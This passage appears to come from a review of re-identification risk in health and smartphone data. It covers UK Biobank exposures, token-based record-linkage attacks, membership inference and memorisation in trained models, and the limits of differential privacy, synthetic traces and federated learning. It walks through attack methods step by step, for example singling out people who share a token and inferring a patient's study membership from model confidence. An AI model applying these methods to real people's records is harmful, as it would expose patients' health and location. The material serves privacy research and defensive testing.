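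A rough calculation suggests that her case was not unusual. UK Biobank recruited people aged 40 to 69, who were born across 360 months, so a file of 400,000 has about 1,100 people born in each month. If one in twenty had the same kind of operation, at dates spread evenly over twenty years, about 56 people would share her birth month and operation. On average, only 0.23 of them would have had it in the same month as she did, so she would be the only match about four times in five.

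medConfidential, a campaign group, argues in medConfidential's *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you* that everyone else is at similar risk, because hundreds of organisations receive the same kind of linked hospital records. This goes too far if the attacker knows only those facts. In a file covering all of England, with perhaps 50,000 people for each birth month, about ten others would match on the same assumptions. An attacker who knew about a second hospital stay could still often pick out the right one.

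The second exposure was deliberate. On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that its data were for sale on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. UK Biobank staff reviewed more than 160 listings. Most offered statistics that were already public or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer data on individual participants, as UK Biobank's oversight committee (2026) reported in June. One seller described tables that covered all 500,000 volunteers and included coded diagnoses.

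A government minister first told Parliament that three Chinese institutions had downloaded the data legitimately, according to AFP's *UK health data of 500,000 people listed for sale in China* (2026). According to the committee, however, two of the institutions told UK Biobank that someone outside the project, a postgraduate in one case and a temporary employee in the other, had used a registered colleague's login. The third case is still unexplained because a screenshot in the listing came from one hospital's project, while the data behind it had gone to another hospital's project.

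The data came from the cloud platform that nearly all new UK Biobank projects have had to use since 2024. The platform blocks researchers from downloading the original files but lets them export their results. UK Biobank believes that the sellers altered participants' records to pass them off as results. Nobody checked the exported files; UK Biobank had planned to introduce an automatic check in 2027 and estimated that manual checks would take more than eighty full-time staff.

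Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. The committee admits that it relies heavily on the institutions' accounts and had little chance to verify them. UK Biobank banned the institutions and closed the platform to all its researchers. By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 volunteers whom the charity could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing. The platform stayed shut for about half a year. On 22 October, Collins announced that an outside security firm had approved the platform, which was awaiting permission from the government and the health-data authorities to reopen in stages, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026).

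Closing the platform does not affect copies downloaded earlier. About 1,500 institutions could download the data before the rules changed in 2024, and about 700 have not confirmed deleting their copies after their contracts ended. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the April listings to argue that checking researchers before they get access is not enough, and that institutions should stay accountable for what happens to the data afterwards. The borrowed logins support this, since vetting the registered researcher does not vet other people who use the same login.

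### How often it happens

UK Biobank says that it knows of no participant in fourteen years who was identified without their help, and its committee expresses this as a rate of less than 1 in 500,000. But UK Biobank can count only the cases it hears about. If it learned of one in every hundred re-identifications, and 300 had occurred, there would still be a chance of about 5% (0.99^300) that it heard of none. One in a hundred is only an illustration, but the April listings suggest that the true proportion is not high. UK Biobank had paid for internet monitoring, yet it learned of a public advertisement from an anonymous email.

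In a 2011 review, El Emam and colleagues searched for published attacks that had actually re-identified people, excluding attacks on genetic data and studies that only estimated the risk. They found fourteen, including those on Netflix and the Massachusetts hospital records, and six of the fourteen involved health data. On average, the attacks re-identified 26% of records. The average for the six attacks on health data was 34%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0% to 74%.

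The 34% comes from five attacks, because the sixth did not report how many records it had searched.

| Attack on health data | Re-identified | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts hospital records | 1 of 135,000 | 0.0007% |
| US researchers, 2006 | 79% of 550 | 79% |
| Illinois cancer registry, court case | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| Canadian researcher, 2009 | 1 of 3,510 | 0.03% |
| US health department's test | 2 of 15,000 | 0.013% |

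The unweighted average of the last column is 34%. Pooling the records instead gives about 457 people re-identified out of 154,080, or 0.3%. Neither figure measures the risk to a patient. Sweeney's attack appears in this table as a near-total failure, although she was looking for only one man in Massachusetts and found him.

El Emam and colleagues draw a different lesson from the review. Only two of the fourteen attacks were on data that someone had de-identified to an existing standard, and only one of those, the health department's Safe Harbor test with its two correct matches, involved health data. The other twelve, they argue, show only that badly de-identified data can be re-identified. (A correction in 2015 added that El Emam had founded a de-identification company, which the competing-interests statement had left out; see El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015), in *Correction*.)

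The review is a fair reply to anyone who cites AOL or Netflix as proof that de-identification never works. A hospital table with five-year age bands is much harder to re-identify than a list of searches. But the review gives little reassurance about passive data. A phone trace consists of exact dates and locations, which Safe Harbor removes. HIPAA also lets an expert certify that the risk is very low, but no attack in the review tested a location trace that an expert had certified.

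Later literature has not filled the gap. Behre, Kesztyüs and colleagues (2026), in *Proposal of a procedure to stratify the reidentification risk of medical data*, cite a count of 30 successful attacks published between 2011 and 2016. They searched the literature up to November 2024 and found so few attempts on patient data that they had to include other kinds of data. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* (2025) adds that no one has published a new method of attack for settings where access is strictly controlled and linking to other data is impossible. This is relevant to a platform that keeps its data from leaving, but the April listings show that data can get out without a new method of attack.

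The chance that someone re-identifies a given person is the chance that anyone tries, multiplied by the chance that the attempt works. Published cases provide some evidence about the second factor but almost none about the first. Eleven of the fourteen attacks in the 2011 review were demonstrations by researchers, who have good reason to publish, whereas a blackmailer or an insurer would want to keep an attack secret. El Emam and colleagues repeat an anecdote that a bank would be unlikely to disclose, about a banker who looked up loan customers in a cancer registry.

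Failed attacks also tend to go unpublished, because journal editors have little interest in an attack that identified nobody. El Emam and colleagues calculated that 23 unpublished attacks with a success rate of 10% would significantly lower their 26% average, and 65 with a rate of 30% would significantly raise it. They considered such numbers plausible, so the average could be too high or too low.

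One successful attack shows that attacks are possible, and Burrill's resignation shows that they can do harm. Estimating how often they succeed requires tests on data de-identified as a careful holder would do it. The sponsors would have to commit to publishing the results before knowing them, and someone would have to be able to check the names. UK Biobank's committee complains of "a lack of hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" on re-identification risk. It has recommended that research organisations jointly commission outside studies, which would have to take account of newer AI models.

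## Linking passive data to patient records and training models on them

The clinic in the hypothetical bipolar study could easily link phone data to hospital records because it knew which patient each code referred to. More often, different organisations hold the two datasets and must first work out which records describe the same person.

The most direct method is to compare names, birth dates and addresses. An organisation that both sides trust receives these details, finds the matches and gives researchers a joined file without them. Hospitals also match patients by name for treatment. *Accuracy of an XGBoost-based privacy preserving record linkage system* describes a module in Epic, a records system, that compares names, addresses, phone numbers and birth dates so that one hospital can fetch another's records before a visit. The drawback is that identifiers from both sides have to be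 brought together in one place.

Organisations can avoid this with tokens, which are codes that each organisation computes from a patient's identifiers before it shares anything. *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program* reports that All of Us, a US research programme, used tokens to link its participants' health records to insurance claims. An analyst combined each person's last name, first initial, sex and birth date into one string, and software from the company Datavant hashed it. Claims data processed in the same way give the same token for the same person. A second token used the sound of the names instead of their spelling, so that Smith and Smyth would still match. *Enabling secure and self determined health data sharing and consent management* lists app data among the sources that tokens could join to health records.

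A hash alone would have the same weakness as the New York taxi codes, because anyone with a voter list could hash every entry and look for matches. *Leveraging real-world data for safety signal detection and risk management* describes a common arrangement that also encrypts the hashes differently for each site, which blocks this attack as long as the keys stay secret.

*Re-identification risk for common privacy preserving patient matching strategies* (Eliazar, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that needs no key, because it exploits people who share a token. Suppose three women called J. Doe were born on 9 May 1990 and live in different parts of the country. They share a token, and the file lists each woman's birth year, sex and three-digit postcode beside it. The attacker sorts a voter list into groups with the same initial, surname, sex and birth date, then looks for a group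 with that birth year and those three postcodes. If only one group fits, it must be the J. Does, and the postcodes show which row belongs to which woman.

The researchers tried this on 25 million people from the voter lists of Florida, North Carolina and Ohio.

| Identifiers in the token | People re-identified |
|---|---|
| First initial, last name, birth date, sex | 0.93% |
| Sound of both names, birth date, sex | 0.57% |
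| Sound of both names, three-digit postcode | 45% |
| Full name, birth date, full postcode | 0.00% |

The token in the first row is built from the same information as the first All of Us token. A larger file makes this attack more effective, because more people share tokens. In simulations of 250 million people, commonly used tokens exposed 10% to 20% of them. Those figures assume that the attacker's named list covers exactly the people in the file. For a file of 50 million, a list four times as large cut the rate from 4.4% to 2.9%. The researchers propose two remedies. One is to have a third party do the matching, though three of the five researchers work for HealthVerity, a company that sells linkage. The other is to choose a more specific token, which is free but misses more matches when someone moves house or misspells a name.

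In a file of 150 patients, almost nobody shares a token, so this attack would fail. The clinic has more reason to worry about the contents of the joined file.

### Two hospital stays and a phone

Suppose Anna spent three nights in hospital in early June and two more nights three weeks later. Before the join, her colleague could find her row only by knowing some of the places she had been. The join adds two admission dates and two discharge dates, which are also quasi-identifiers. Someone who remembers only when Anna was in hospital can now find her row and read the whole trace.

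Anna's two stays would almost certainly single her out among everyone the hospital treated. For a rough estimate, suppose the hospital admits 50 adults a day and 15% of them return within thirty days, spread evenly over that time. Of the 49 other people admitted on the same day as Anna, an average of 49 × 0.15 / 30, or about 0.25, would also return on the same day as she did. If one stay in five has the right length, matching both discharge dates as well reduces this to about 0.01.

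The match also works in reverse. A company that holds location data under people's names could list the phones that spent those five nights in the hospital and were elsewhere in between. The list might include a husband who stayed overnight with Anna, but the age and sex in the hospital record would usually rule him out.

### Dinerstein v. Google

Matt Dinerstein, a former patient at the University of Chicago's hospital who had a phone with Google apps on it, argued in a lawsuit that Google could match the times of his visits to the dates in the hospital's de-identified records. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois in *Dinerstein v. Google* (2020), the university gave Google the de-identified records of every adult it had treated between January 2010 and June 2016, and the two used them to train models that predict readmissions and other medical events.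 The records kept the dates of service and included free-text notes. Dinerstein had been an inpatient from 4 to 7 June and from 25 to 27 June 2015, according to *Update from LitLand* (2019), a commentary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

His complaint also cited a news report of a study that, in the court's paraphrase, re-identified 95% of adults' health records from movement trackers. This is evidently the activity study by Na and colleagues, which used survey data instead of health records and relied on demographic facts for most of its matches, so this argument was much weaker than the one about dates.

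Neither court that heard the case decided whether the match would work. The district judge dismissed the suit in 2020, mostly because Dinerstein's allegations did not amount to a valid claim under state law. In July 2023 the federal appeals court upheld the dismissal because he lacked standing. A federal court can hear a claim only from someone who has suffered, or is about to suffer, a concrete injury. The Illinois State Bar Association's summary, *Dinerstein v. Google* (2023), notes that Dinerstein had not alleged that Google took any step to identify him, and the judges regarded the risk that it would as hypothetical. They also held that any broken promise of confidentiality had caused him no concrete injury.

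Morgan Lewis' *Privacy Class Action Against Google, University of Chicago Medical Center Rejected* (2023), another law firm's commentary, reads the ruling as requiring "some bad intent or actual bad act", and adds that there was no evidence of faulty anonymisation. But the case ended before anyone had to produce evidence, so the ruling does not establish that the records were safe. The ruling also leaves patients with a practical problem, because a company would run such a match on its own computers and they would have little chance of finding out.

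### Working out who was in the training data

A clinic may share a model trained on its joined file even if it never releases the file itself. Models tend to be slightly more confident about examples they were trained on than about new ones, and membership inference uses this difference to infer whether a particular record was in the training data. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) traces the method to work by Shokri and colleagues in 2017.

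Suppose an insurer has a week of Anna's phone data from another app and wants to know whether she was in the bipolar study. It could proceed as follows.

1. It computes the features for Anna's week and asks the clinic's relapse model for a prediction. The model gives the correct answer, that no admission followed, a probability of 87%.
2. It trains many models of its own on similar patients, including Anna's week in half of them and leaving it out of the rest.
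3. It records how confident each of these models is about her week. Say that the models trained without it average 73%, and those trained with it average 88%.
4. It checks which group the clinic's model resembles more.

The last step uses log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which spread out probabilities near 0 and 1. The two averages become 1.0 and 2.0, and the clinic's 87% becomes 1.9. If both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 1.9 is about five times as likely with Anna's week in the training data as without it.

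The odds that Anna took part are five to one, or 83%, only if the insurer already thought the chance was one in two. If she was one of a thousand people equally likely to have filled a single place in the study, the chance rises only to about 0.5%. The insurer also needs to have her data to begin with, so the attack is most useful to someone who already has a reason to suspect that she took part.

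Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured how exposed each individual patient is. They used seven datasets of medical images, ECGs and emergency-department records, and trained 200 models on each, every time with a random half of the patients. For each record they calculated

A = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²)),

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds from models trained with the record, μ₀ and σ₀ are the same for models trained without it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A is the probability that a model trained with the record is more confident about it than a model trained without it. An A of 0.5 means that the attacker is guessing, and 1 means that the attack always works. For Anna's invented week, it is 0.92.

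On average across all records, the attacks did little better than guessing, but they worked almost perfectly on a few patients in every dataset. Larger models exposed more people. In the skin-image dataset, no images had an A of at least 0.95 with the smallest network, but one in ten did with a large one. That dataset doesn't record which images belong to the same patient, so the researchers counted each image as a separate person. Small groups were often overrepresented among the most exposed records. For example, the share of patients insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, was more than twice as high in the most exposed 1% of emergency records as in the whole dataset.

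Knolle and colleagues gave each patient the score of their most exposed record, which biases the scores upwards for patients with many records, but not by enough to explain the near-perfect scores. With 200 models, the standard error is about 0.04 for a record with a true A of 0.5, so even the highest of eighteen such scores would typically be below 0.6. A more serious limitation is that an outsider could not normally train a hundred models on the same pool of patients. In a more realistic attack on two public chest X-ray models, the researchers used one ready-made model for comparison and reached average scores of 0.61 and 0.65. But the patients inside and outside the training data came from different hospitals, so the attack may have worked partly by detecting which hospital an X-ray came from.

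The same problem affects the experiment closest to wearable data. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* tested four kinds of model on five ECG datasets, most of them day-long recordings from portable monitors. The attacker combined many ten-second stretches from each person and set a threshold meant to wrongly flag 1% of people who were not in the training data. With access to the embeddings, the attack found every tested participant in the two most exposed datasets for two of the models. In the dataset with the most recordings, it found 6% to 28% of tested participants, depending on the model.

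The outsiders in that test all came from other datasets, with different equipment and patients, so a perfect score may mean only that the attack could tell one dataset from another. Some of the reported rates are simple fractions such as 5/6 and 1/3, which suggests only a handful of test subjects, too few to measure a 1% false-alarm rate. The results are a good reason to test such models before sharing them, but they don't reliably show how often an attack on a wearable company's model would succeed.

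### What a model remembers about a patient

Membership inference reveals only that a person was in the data, but a model that has memorised a patient's record could reproduce details from it. Researchers have recently tested for this in generative models of hospital records. These models represent a patient's history as a sequence of codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests, and predict the next code much as a language model predicts the next word.

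Memorisation is hard to distinguish from medical inference. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) gave one such model the start of a patient's record, with any sensitive diagnosis removed, and generated many possible continuations. They flagged a patient if more than 30% of the continuations contained a sensitive diagnosis. The model triggered no flags when given only the patient's age, but 202 flags for mental illness when given fifty codes from the record. Of these flags, 72% were correct, though they covered only 11% of the patients who had such a diagnosis.

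A flagged prediction may be correct because the model has learned general medical patterns. One patient's record included a very low count of a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, as a doctor might have. The researchers were more concerned about a 48-year-old for whom the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations, based on little more than a history of falls. This could also be a general pattern, since drinking causes falls. To find out, they changed the ages in flagged records. In the two cases they present in detail, the predictions hardly changed when the new age was close to the original, which suggests that the model had learned about a type of patient rather than one person.

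Comparing patients inside and outside the training data is a more direct test. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, using a model trained on 228,508 patients from the same Boston hospital dataset. They took 300 training patients and 300 others, all with a diagnosis of depression, and gave the model just enough of each record to distinguish that patient from everyone in the training data. At the model's best stage of training, there was no detectable difference between the groups, with depression appearing in 16.4% of the continuations for training patients and 16.8% for the others.

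An attacker would learn little from these continuations, because depression also appeared in 11% of those for training patients who had no depression diagnosis. About 12% of all patients had the diagnosis, and a single continuation that mentions depression raises the probability that the patient has it only from 12% to about 17%.

In another test, Stibbe and colleagues added a random letter, A or B, to the end of every patient's record and trained a new model. Medical knowledge doesn't help predict the letter, so a model that gets it right more than half the time must have memorised something about individual patients. The model scored 0.549 for training patients and 0.500 for others, on a scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. When the researchers deliberately overtrained a model on only 1,000 patients, it scored 1.000 for those patients and still 0.500 for others.

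The overtrained model is a warning for small studies, because overtraining is harder to avoid with 150 patients than with 228,508. The reassuring results for the large model are averages, and Knolle and colleagues found that an average can be near 0.5 even when a few people are almost completely exposed. If Anna were one of them, deleting her file after training would not remove her from the model.

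These experiments used images, ECGs and hospital records. For text, Tonekaboni and colleagues cite an earlier study in which simple probes failed to extract patients' identities from a language model trained on clinical notes. It is uncertain how far any of these rates apply to models trained on phone data. A relapse model that takes ten weekly numbers and returns one probability can store far less of a patient's history than a network with tens of millions of parameters. A model that generates whole location traces would be more like the hospital-record models, and it could do more damage, because a single memorised trace shows where someone lives. Phone studies also tend to have few participants and many similar records for each one, and both make it easier for a model to memorise individuals.

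### Recognising the person instead of the disease

Research on whether diagnostic models are as accurate as they seem has produced direct evidence that models trained on phone data learn to recognise individuals. If each person contributed many recordings and the researchers split these at random between training and test data, the same people end up in both. The model can then score well by recognising a person and reproducing their diagnosis from the training data, a problem called identity confounding.

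*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* gives a simple example in which two healthy people always walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease always walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If ten recordings of each person are divided at random between training and test sets, a model gets every test recording right, because the training set contains the same speed with the same diagnosis. When the model is tested on a person who is not in the training set, it is right about half the time.

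Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, measured the effect in mPower, a smartphone study of Parkinson's disease. They shuffled the diagnoses between people but kept all of each person's recordings under the same label. The shuffled labels contained no information about who was ill, so a model could score above 0.5 only by recognising people. They then split the recordings at random, trained a model on one part, tested it on the other, and repeated the whole procedure a thousand times.

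With voice recordings from 11 patients and 11 healthy people, the models trained on shuffled diagnoses scored about 0.95. A model trained on the true diagnoses did no better, so it was probably learning little or nothing about Parkinson's disease. With recordings of people tapping the screen, the model trained on the true diagnoses beat nearly all the models trained on shuffled diagnoses, so it had learned something about the disease as well as about the people. Recognising people became harder as the researchers added more of them, but the scores for shuffled diagnoses stayed above 0.5 even with 240 people in the voice test and 290 in the tapping test.

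Voice and tapping tests are active data because participants perform them on request, but movement sensors show a similar effect. *IMU-Bench* (2026) reports that a public dataset of wrist movements included one person twice, under different ID numbers in the training and test data. Every model recognised this person's activities more accurately than those of the other five people in the test data, with an accuracy of 88% to 100%, against 38% to 88% for the others. However, the models were recognising activities, not a disease, and the comparison rests on one person.

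Chaibub Neto and colleagues cite a review by Saeb and colleagues in which 28 of 62 diagnostic studies with repeated measurements had made the mistake of dividing their data by recording. In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026), dividing Parkinson's voice data this way raised the score by 0.11 to 0.20. On a second dataset, models that estimated the severity of each patient's disease had achieved a modest result, but when tested on new patients they did no better than predicting the average severity for everyone.

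The remedy is to put all of a person's recordings on the same side of the split between training and test data. In the invented study, the four weeks before Anna's admission all carry the label 1. If three were in the training data and one in the test data, the model could label the fourth correctly because it resembled the other three, without having learned anything about relapse in other patients. Dividing by patient prevents this but leaves few relapses to test on. With a fifth of the patients held back, only about six of the thirty who were admitted would be in the test data.

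Privacy protections can also fail when they apply to each record instead of each person. Differential privacy limits how much one entry can influence a model, but *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) points out that training methods usually treat each record as an entry, so a patient who contributes fifty-two weeks of data is much less protected than the stated limit suggests.

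## Tests of the protections: coarser data, added noise, synthetic traces and controlled access

K-anonymity works poorly on location data because an attacker might know any point in a trace. Gadotti and colleagues base their case against releasing individual records on this problem. They think statistics, trained models and synthetic data can offer a better balance between privacy and usefulness, but warn that none of these is inherently anonymous. They advise data holders to combine mathematical guarantees with trial attacks.

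### Coarser places, released again and again

Coarser places and times mostly raise the number of points an attacker needs, as the unicity studies found. A series of coarse positions can also reveal more than each does alone. Suppose one published area covers both banks of a river, and the area published twenty seconds later covers only the north bank. If the nearest bridge is a kilometre away, a person on foot must have been on the north bank both times.

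Cui, Zhang and Pei (*Learning to Attack*, 2025) tested how much an attacker gains from such reasoning. They hid each position in a block of at least ten map squares, most of them about 100 metres wide, so a random guess at any one moment had at most a one-in-ten chance of being right. Their program used only the published blocks to estimate how people tend to move between squares, then worked out the most likely route through each series of blocks. In four datasets, two of them artificial, its average error was 22% to 31% smaller than that of an attacker who picked a random square from each block. The largest error in each trace shrank by only about 5% on average.

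Random guessing is a weak comparison, however, because an attacker could do better by always naming the middle square of the block. According to the paper, the true position always lay exactly two squares from the middle, so this attacker would have been 199 metres out in the Beijing data, compared with 204 metres for the program and 265 for random guessing. Naming the middle square also beats the program in the other three datasets. The river example still holds, but the experiment doesn't show that the program learned anything useful from the sequence.

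### Totals instead of traces

A data holder can also publish only totals, such as the number of phones at each mast in each hour. An attacker can then try to work out whether a particular person's data went into the totals, which is called membership inference. *Knock Knock, Who's There?* (Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro, 2017) reported the first such attack on location totals. In one version, the attacker knew the target's movements and had traces of other people from the same place and period. The attacker added up many random groups of these traces, half of them including the target, and trained a program to distinguish totals that included the target from those that didn't. With 100 people per group, the program scored up to 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

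Guan, Cretu and colleagues (2024), in *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data*, showed that an attacker doesn't need other people's traces. Companies have dismissed the risk because few attackers have such traces. The published totals show which masts and hours are busy, and an attacker can use them to estimate how active people are. Guan and colleagues used these patterns to create artificial people, adapting the simulation that Farzanehfar's team had built to study unicity, and trained the attack on groups of them. In tests on groups of 1,000 people, the attack scored at least 0.99 on both a month of phone records from a Latin American city and a week of tweets from Milan.

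A group of 1,000 offers so little protection in the phone data because about 500 masts and 720 hours produce about 360,000 totals, most of which must be very small. If Anna was at a particular mast at 3 a.m. and the total for that mast and hour is zero, she was not in the group. If the total is at least one for every place and hour she visited, she probably was.

Hiding small totals removes these clues, but it also removes most of the data. When Guan and colleagues replaced every total of 1 with zero, the attack still scored above 0.9 on both datasets. Replacing every total up to 5 brought the score below 0.55 but removed 99% of the non-zero totals.

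Most of these tests gave the attacker the target's whole trace. In a harder test on the phone data, which added some noise and hid totals of 1, an attacker who knew a random tenth of the target's visits still scored 0.84. Knowing the places without the times was much less useful. Like membership inference on trained models, the attack mainly threatens people whom the attacker already suspects of taking part.

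Aggregate totals suit questions about populations, such as how far a city's residents travelled during a lockdown, but they can't be used to train a model to predict relapse. That training requires each patient's weekly data, linked to that patient's own admissions.

### Rebuilding paths from totals

In *Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tried to turn totals back into individual paths. Their attacker knew nothing about anyone in the data and relied on three habits that most people share.

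1. People stay put at night. If one phone is at the harbour mast at 3:00 and one is there at 3:30, it is probably the same phone.
2. People keep moving the way they were moving. By day, the program extends each path in a straight line at its current speed, then assigns the next half-hour's positions to the paths so that the total distance from these predictions is as small as possible.
3. People repeat themselves. The program joins Monday's paths to Tuesday's by matching those that spend their time at the same masts.

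The program placed 73% of points correctly for 100,000 customers of a Chinese mobile operator and 91% for 15,500 users of an app. Merging masts into districts raised accuracy for the operator's customers to 89%, because there were fewer places to confuse. Merging also made the recovered paths more alike, so a person's two most visited places were enough to single out 62% of the paths, down from 95%.

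These results probably overstate the danger. The app users spent 76% of their time at a single mast, so a program that always predicted no movement would do well. Xu and colleagues also filled gaps in the records by drawing straight lines between known positions. The operator's customers averaged 261 records each for the week's 336 half-hours, so at least 22% of the positions were filled in this way. A program that predicts straight-line movement will tend to get these positions right. Xu and colleagues also report an accuracy of only about 50% for 100,000 people in a separate test of group size.

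Nobody outside Xu and colleagues' team could check their attack, because the data were private and the paper left out details of the program. D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues (2024) rebuilt it in *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash* and ran it on public data. It placed at most 41% of points correctly, and an improved version reached 54%. They call the original figures over-exaggerated but still consider the leak real. However, their test was far from realistic. The better results come from groups of about forty people in Beijing, whose journeys the researchers had shifted to a common starting date and padded with long periods of standing still. Xu and colleagues had reported about 99% for small groups, so the result evidently depends heavily on the data. A clinic that wants to publish totals for 150 patients would have to run the attack on its own file to find out how much could be recovered.

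### Noise and differential privacy

Each of these attacks uses some knowledge that a data holder might not have foreseen. Differential privacy avoids having to guess, because its guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows. The holder adds random noise to a result before publishing it, with enough noise that, for every possible result,

Pr(result with an entry in the data) ≤ e^ε × Pr(result without it),

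and the same with the two sides exchanged. A smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 1, e^ε is 2.72. If an attacker thinks there is an even chance that the entry is in the data, the result can raise that chance to at most 2.72/3.72, or 73%.

Suppose the clinic publishes the number of its 150 patients who were near the hospital at noon on 3 June. Including or removing Anna's data changes this count by at most 1. The usual method is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero and falls by a factor of e for every distance b, called the scale. Moving the peak by 1 changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^(1/b), so a scale of 1 gives ε = 1. The published count is then wrong by 1 on average, and by more than 3 about 5% of the time.

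Now suppose the clinic publishes hourly counts for many places, and that one patient can change 300 of them by 1 each. If every count had noise of scale 1, each could multiply the odds by e, and all of them together could multiply the odds by e^300. To keep the combined factor at e, each count can contribute a factor of only e^(1/300), which requires a scale of 300. In general,

b = Δ / ε,

where Δ, the sensitivity, is the total change that one entry can make to all the published numbers. Every count is now wrong by 300 on average, in a study with 150 patients.

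A year-long trace needs far more noise. A phone that adds 1 to one place's count every hour changes 8,760 counts in a year, so protecting the whole person at ε = 1 takes a scale of 8,760. The clinic could instead protect any single day, which takes a scale of 24. An outsider then couldn't tell with any confidence whether Anna went to the psychiatric clinic on 3 June. But if she went every Tuesday, the evidence from her visits would add up, and the guarantee for her whole year of data would be only ε = 365. The factor e^365 has 159 digits, which is far too large to put a useful limit on what an outsider could learn about her.

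A looser definition, which allows a small probability δ that the limit fails, needs less noise. With δ at one in a million, the standard formula for bell-shaped noise gives a standard deviation of about 92 for the 300 counts, compared with 424 for Laplace noise. For the full year, the standard deviation is about 500, so a noisy version of a count that can't exceed 150 would still be useless.

The noise is manageable when the clinic publishes very little. It could release one number for the whole year, such as how many patients visited fewer places than usual in the month before an admission. Each patient changes that number by at most 1, so noise with a scale of 1 protects their entire trace. Training a model with differential privacy works similarly. The program limits how much each entry can influence each training step and adds noise to the result. For the guarantee to cover Anna, all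 her weeks have to count as one entry, and with only 150 patients the noise can easily hide the pattern.

### A guarantee for one trip

There was a dispute over the unit of protection in data from Google. Bassolas and colleagues had studied cities using weekly counts of how many people travelled between pairs of places, from 300 million Google Maps users. Google had added noise to the counts, with an ε of 0.66, and removed counts below 100. The researchers wrote that the data could raise an attacker's certainty that someone was included from 50%, a random guess, to at most about 66%.

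Houssiau, Rocher and de Montjoye (2022), in *On the difficulty of achieving Differential Privacy in practice*, pointed out that the ε of 0.66 applies only to someone who makes a single trip. A person who makes ten different trips a day can change 70 counts in a week, which gives an ε of 70 × 0.66 = 46.2. Over a year, ε reaches 2,402. They also simulated an attack on a week with 32 different trips, the number that one of the three researchers had made, and the attacker was right 95.4% of the time.

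The attacker in that simulation knew everyone else's records, which Houssiau and colleagues concede is probably unrealistic when a company shares totals with trusted researchers. Their calculation also appears to treat all 32 trips as visible, although some would probably have been on routes with fewer than 100 travellers. Bassolas, Barbosa-Filho and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to*, describe the data as highly aggregated. These points affect how likely an attack is, but the guarantee still applies to a trip rather than a person.

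Guan and colleagues compared noise that protected one visit with noise that protected a person's whole day, both at ε = 1. Their membership attack still scored at least 0.9 on both datasets with the first, but below 0.55 with the second. They did not test noise that protected a person's entire record. They limited the noise to a scale of 20 by capping each phone user at 20 visits a day. But 1,000 people spread over 500 masts average only two per mast, so that much noise would hide almost all the information in a mast's hourly count. It would distort totals for whole districts or millions of people much less.

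A failed attack is also weaker evidence of safety than a guarantee. On the Milan data, with ε = 4 for each day, one version of the attack scored 0.54. When Guan and colleagues trained it on pairs of groups that differed only in whether they included the target, it scored 0.83 against the same noise. A data holder who tried only the first version would have thought the totals were safe.

### Synthetic traces

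Synthetic data are artificial records that a model generates to resemble real ones. In principle, a synthetic trace corresponds to no real person, but many generators make each trace by distorting one person's real trace. Cherigui, Guépin and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual Perspective on Synthetic Trajectory Generators*, call these generators blurring models. They tested two of them, along with one generator that starts from random noise.

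Blurring models protect privacy less than their designers' tests suggested, because those tests used a program trained only on real traces. In data on 193 Foursquare users in New York, that program correctly linked 94% of real traces to their owners, but only 46% of blurred ones. When Cherigui and colleagues trained it on blurred traces, as an attacker could, it linked 76% of them.

They also devised a membership attack that measures the distance between a target's real trace and the most similar published one. If the distance is below a threshold, the attacker concludes that the target's trace was among those blurred. Against one of the models, the attack was right 98.5% of the time on the New York data, or 82% when the attacker knew only a quarter of the target's visits. The other model protected traces somewhat better, with the attack right 74% to 92% of the time in the main tests. The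 attack had similar success when the attacker set the threshold from the published traces alone.

The blurred traces were also poor substitutes for the real ones. About 8% of the real New York traces counted as implausible, compared with 56% and 61% of the blurred ones. In Beijing data, a program predicted people's next location correctly 51% of the time with real traces and 13% or 14% of the time with blurred ones.

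The generator that starts from noise does not copy particular people, so this attack could not be applied to it and its privacy remains untested. It could still have memorised traces from its training data, as other undefended models do. The prediction program was right only 5% of the time with this generator's traces. None of the tests measured whether synthetic traces change before a synthetic relapse as real traces do before a real one, which is what a clinic would most need to know.

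### Federated learning

Federated learning trains a model without moving the records from where they are held. A server sends the current model to each phone or hospital, which works out how the model should change to fit its own data and sends back only that change, called an update. The server averages the updates, adjusts the model and repeats the process. Gadotti and colleagues class this as a distributed trust model, since no central organisation has to hold everyone's records.

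An update can still reveal the data behind it. Suppose the relapse model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each weekly feature by a weight, adds a constant and converts the sum to a probability. It predicts a 20% chance that an admission will follow Anna's week, and one does, so the label is 1. The update for the constant is the prediction minus the label, 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The update for each weight is −0.8 times the feature. If Anna used her phone for 3.5 hours after midnight that week, her phone sends −0.8 × 3.5 = −2.8 for that weight. The server divides −2.8 by −0.8 to recover the 3.5 hours, and the minus sign on the −0.8 shows that she was admitted.

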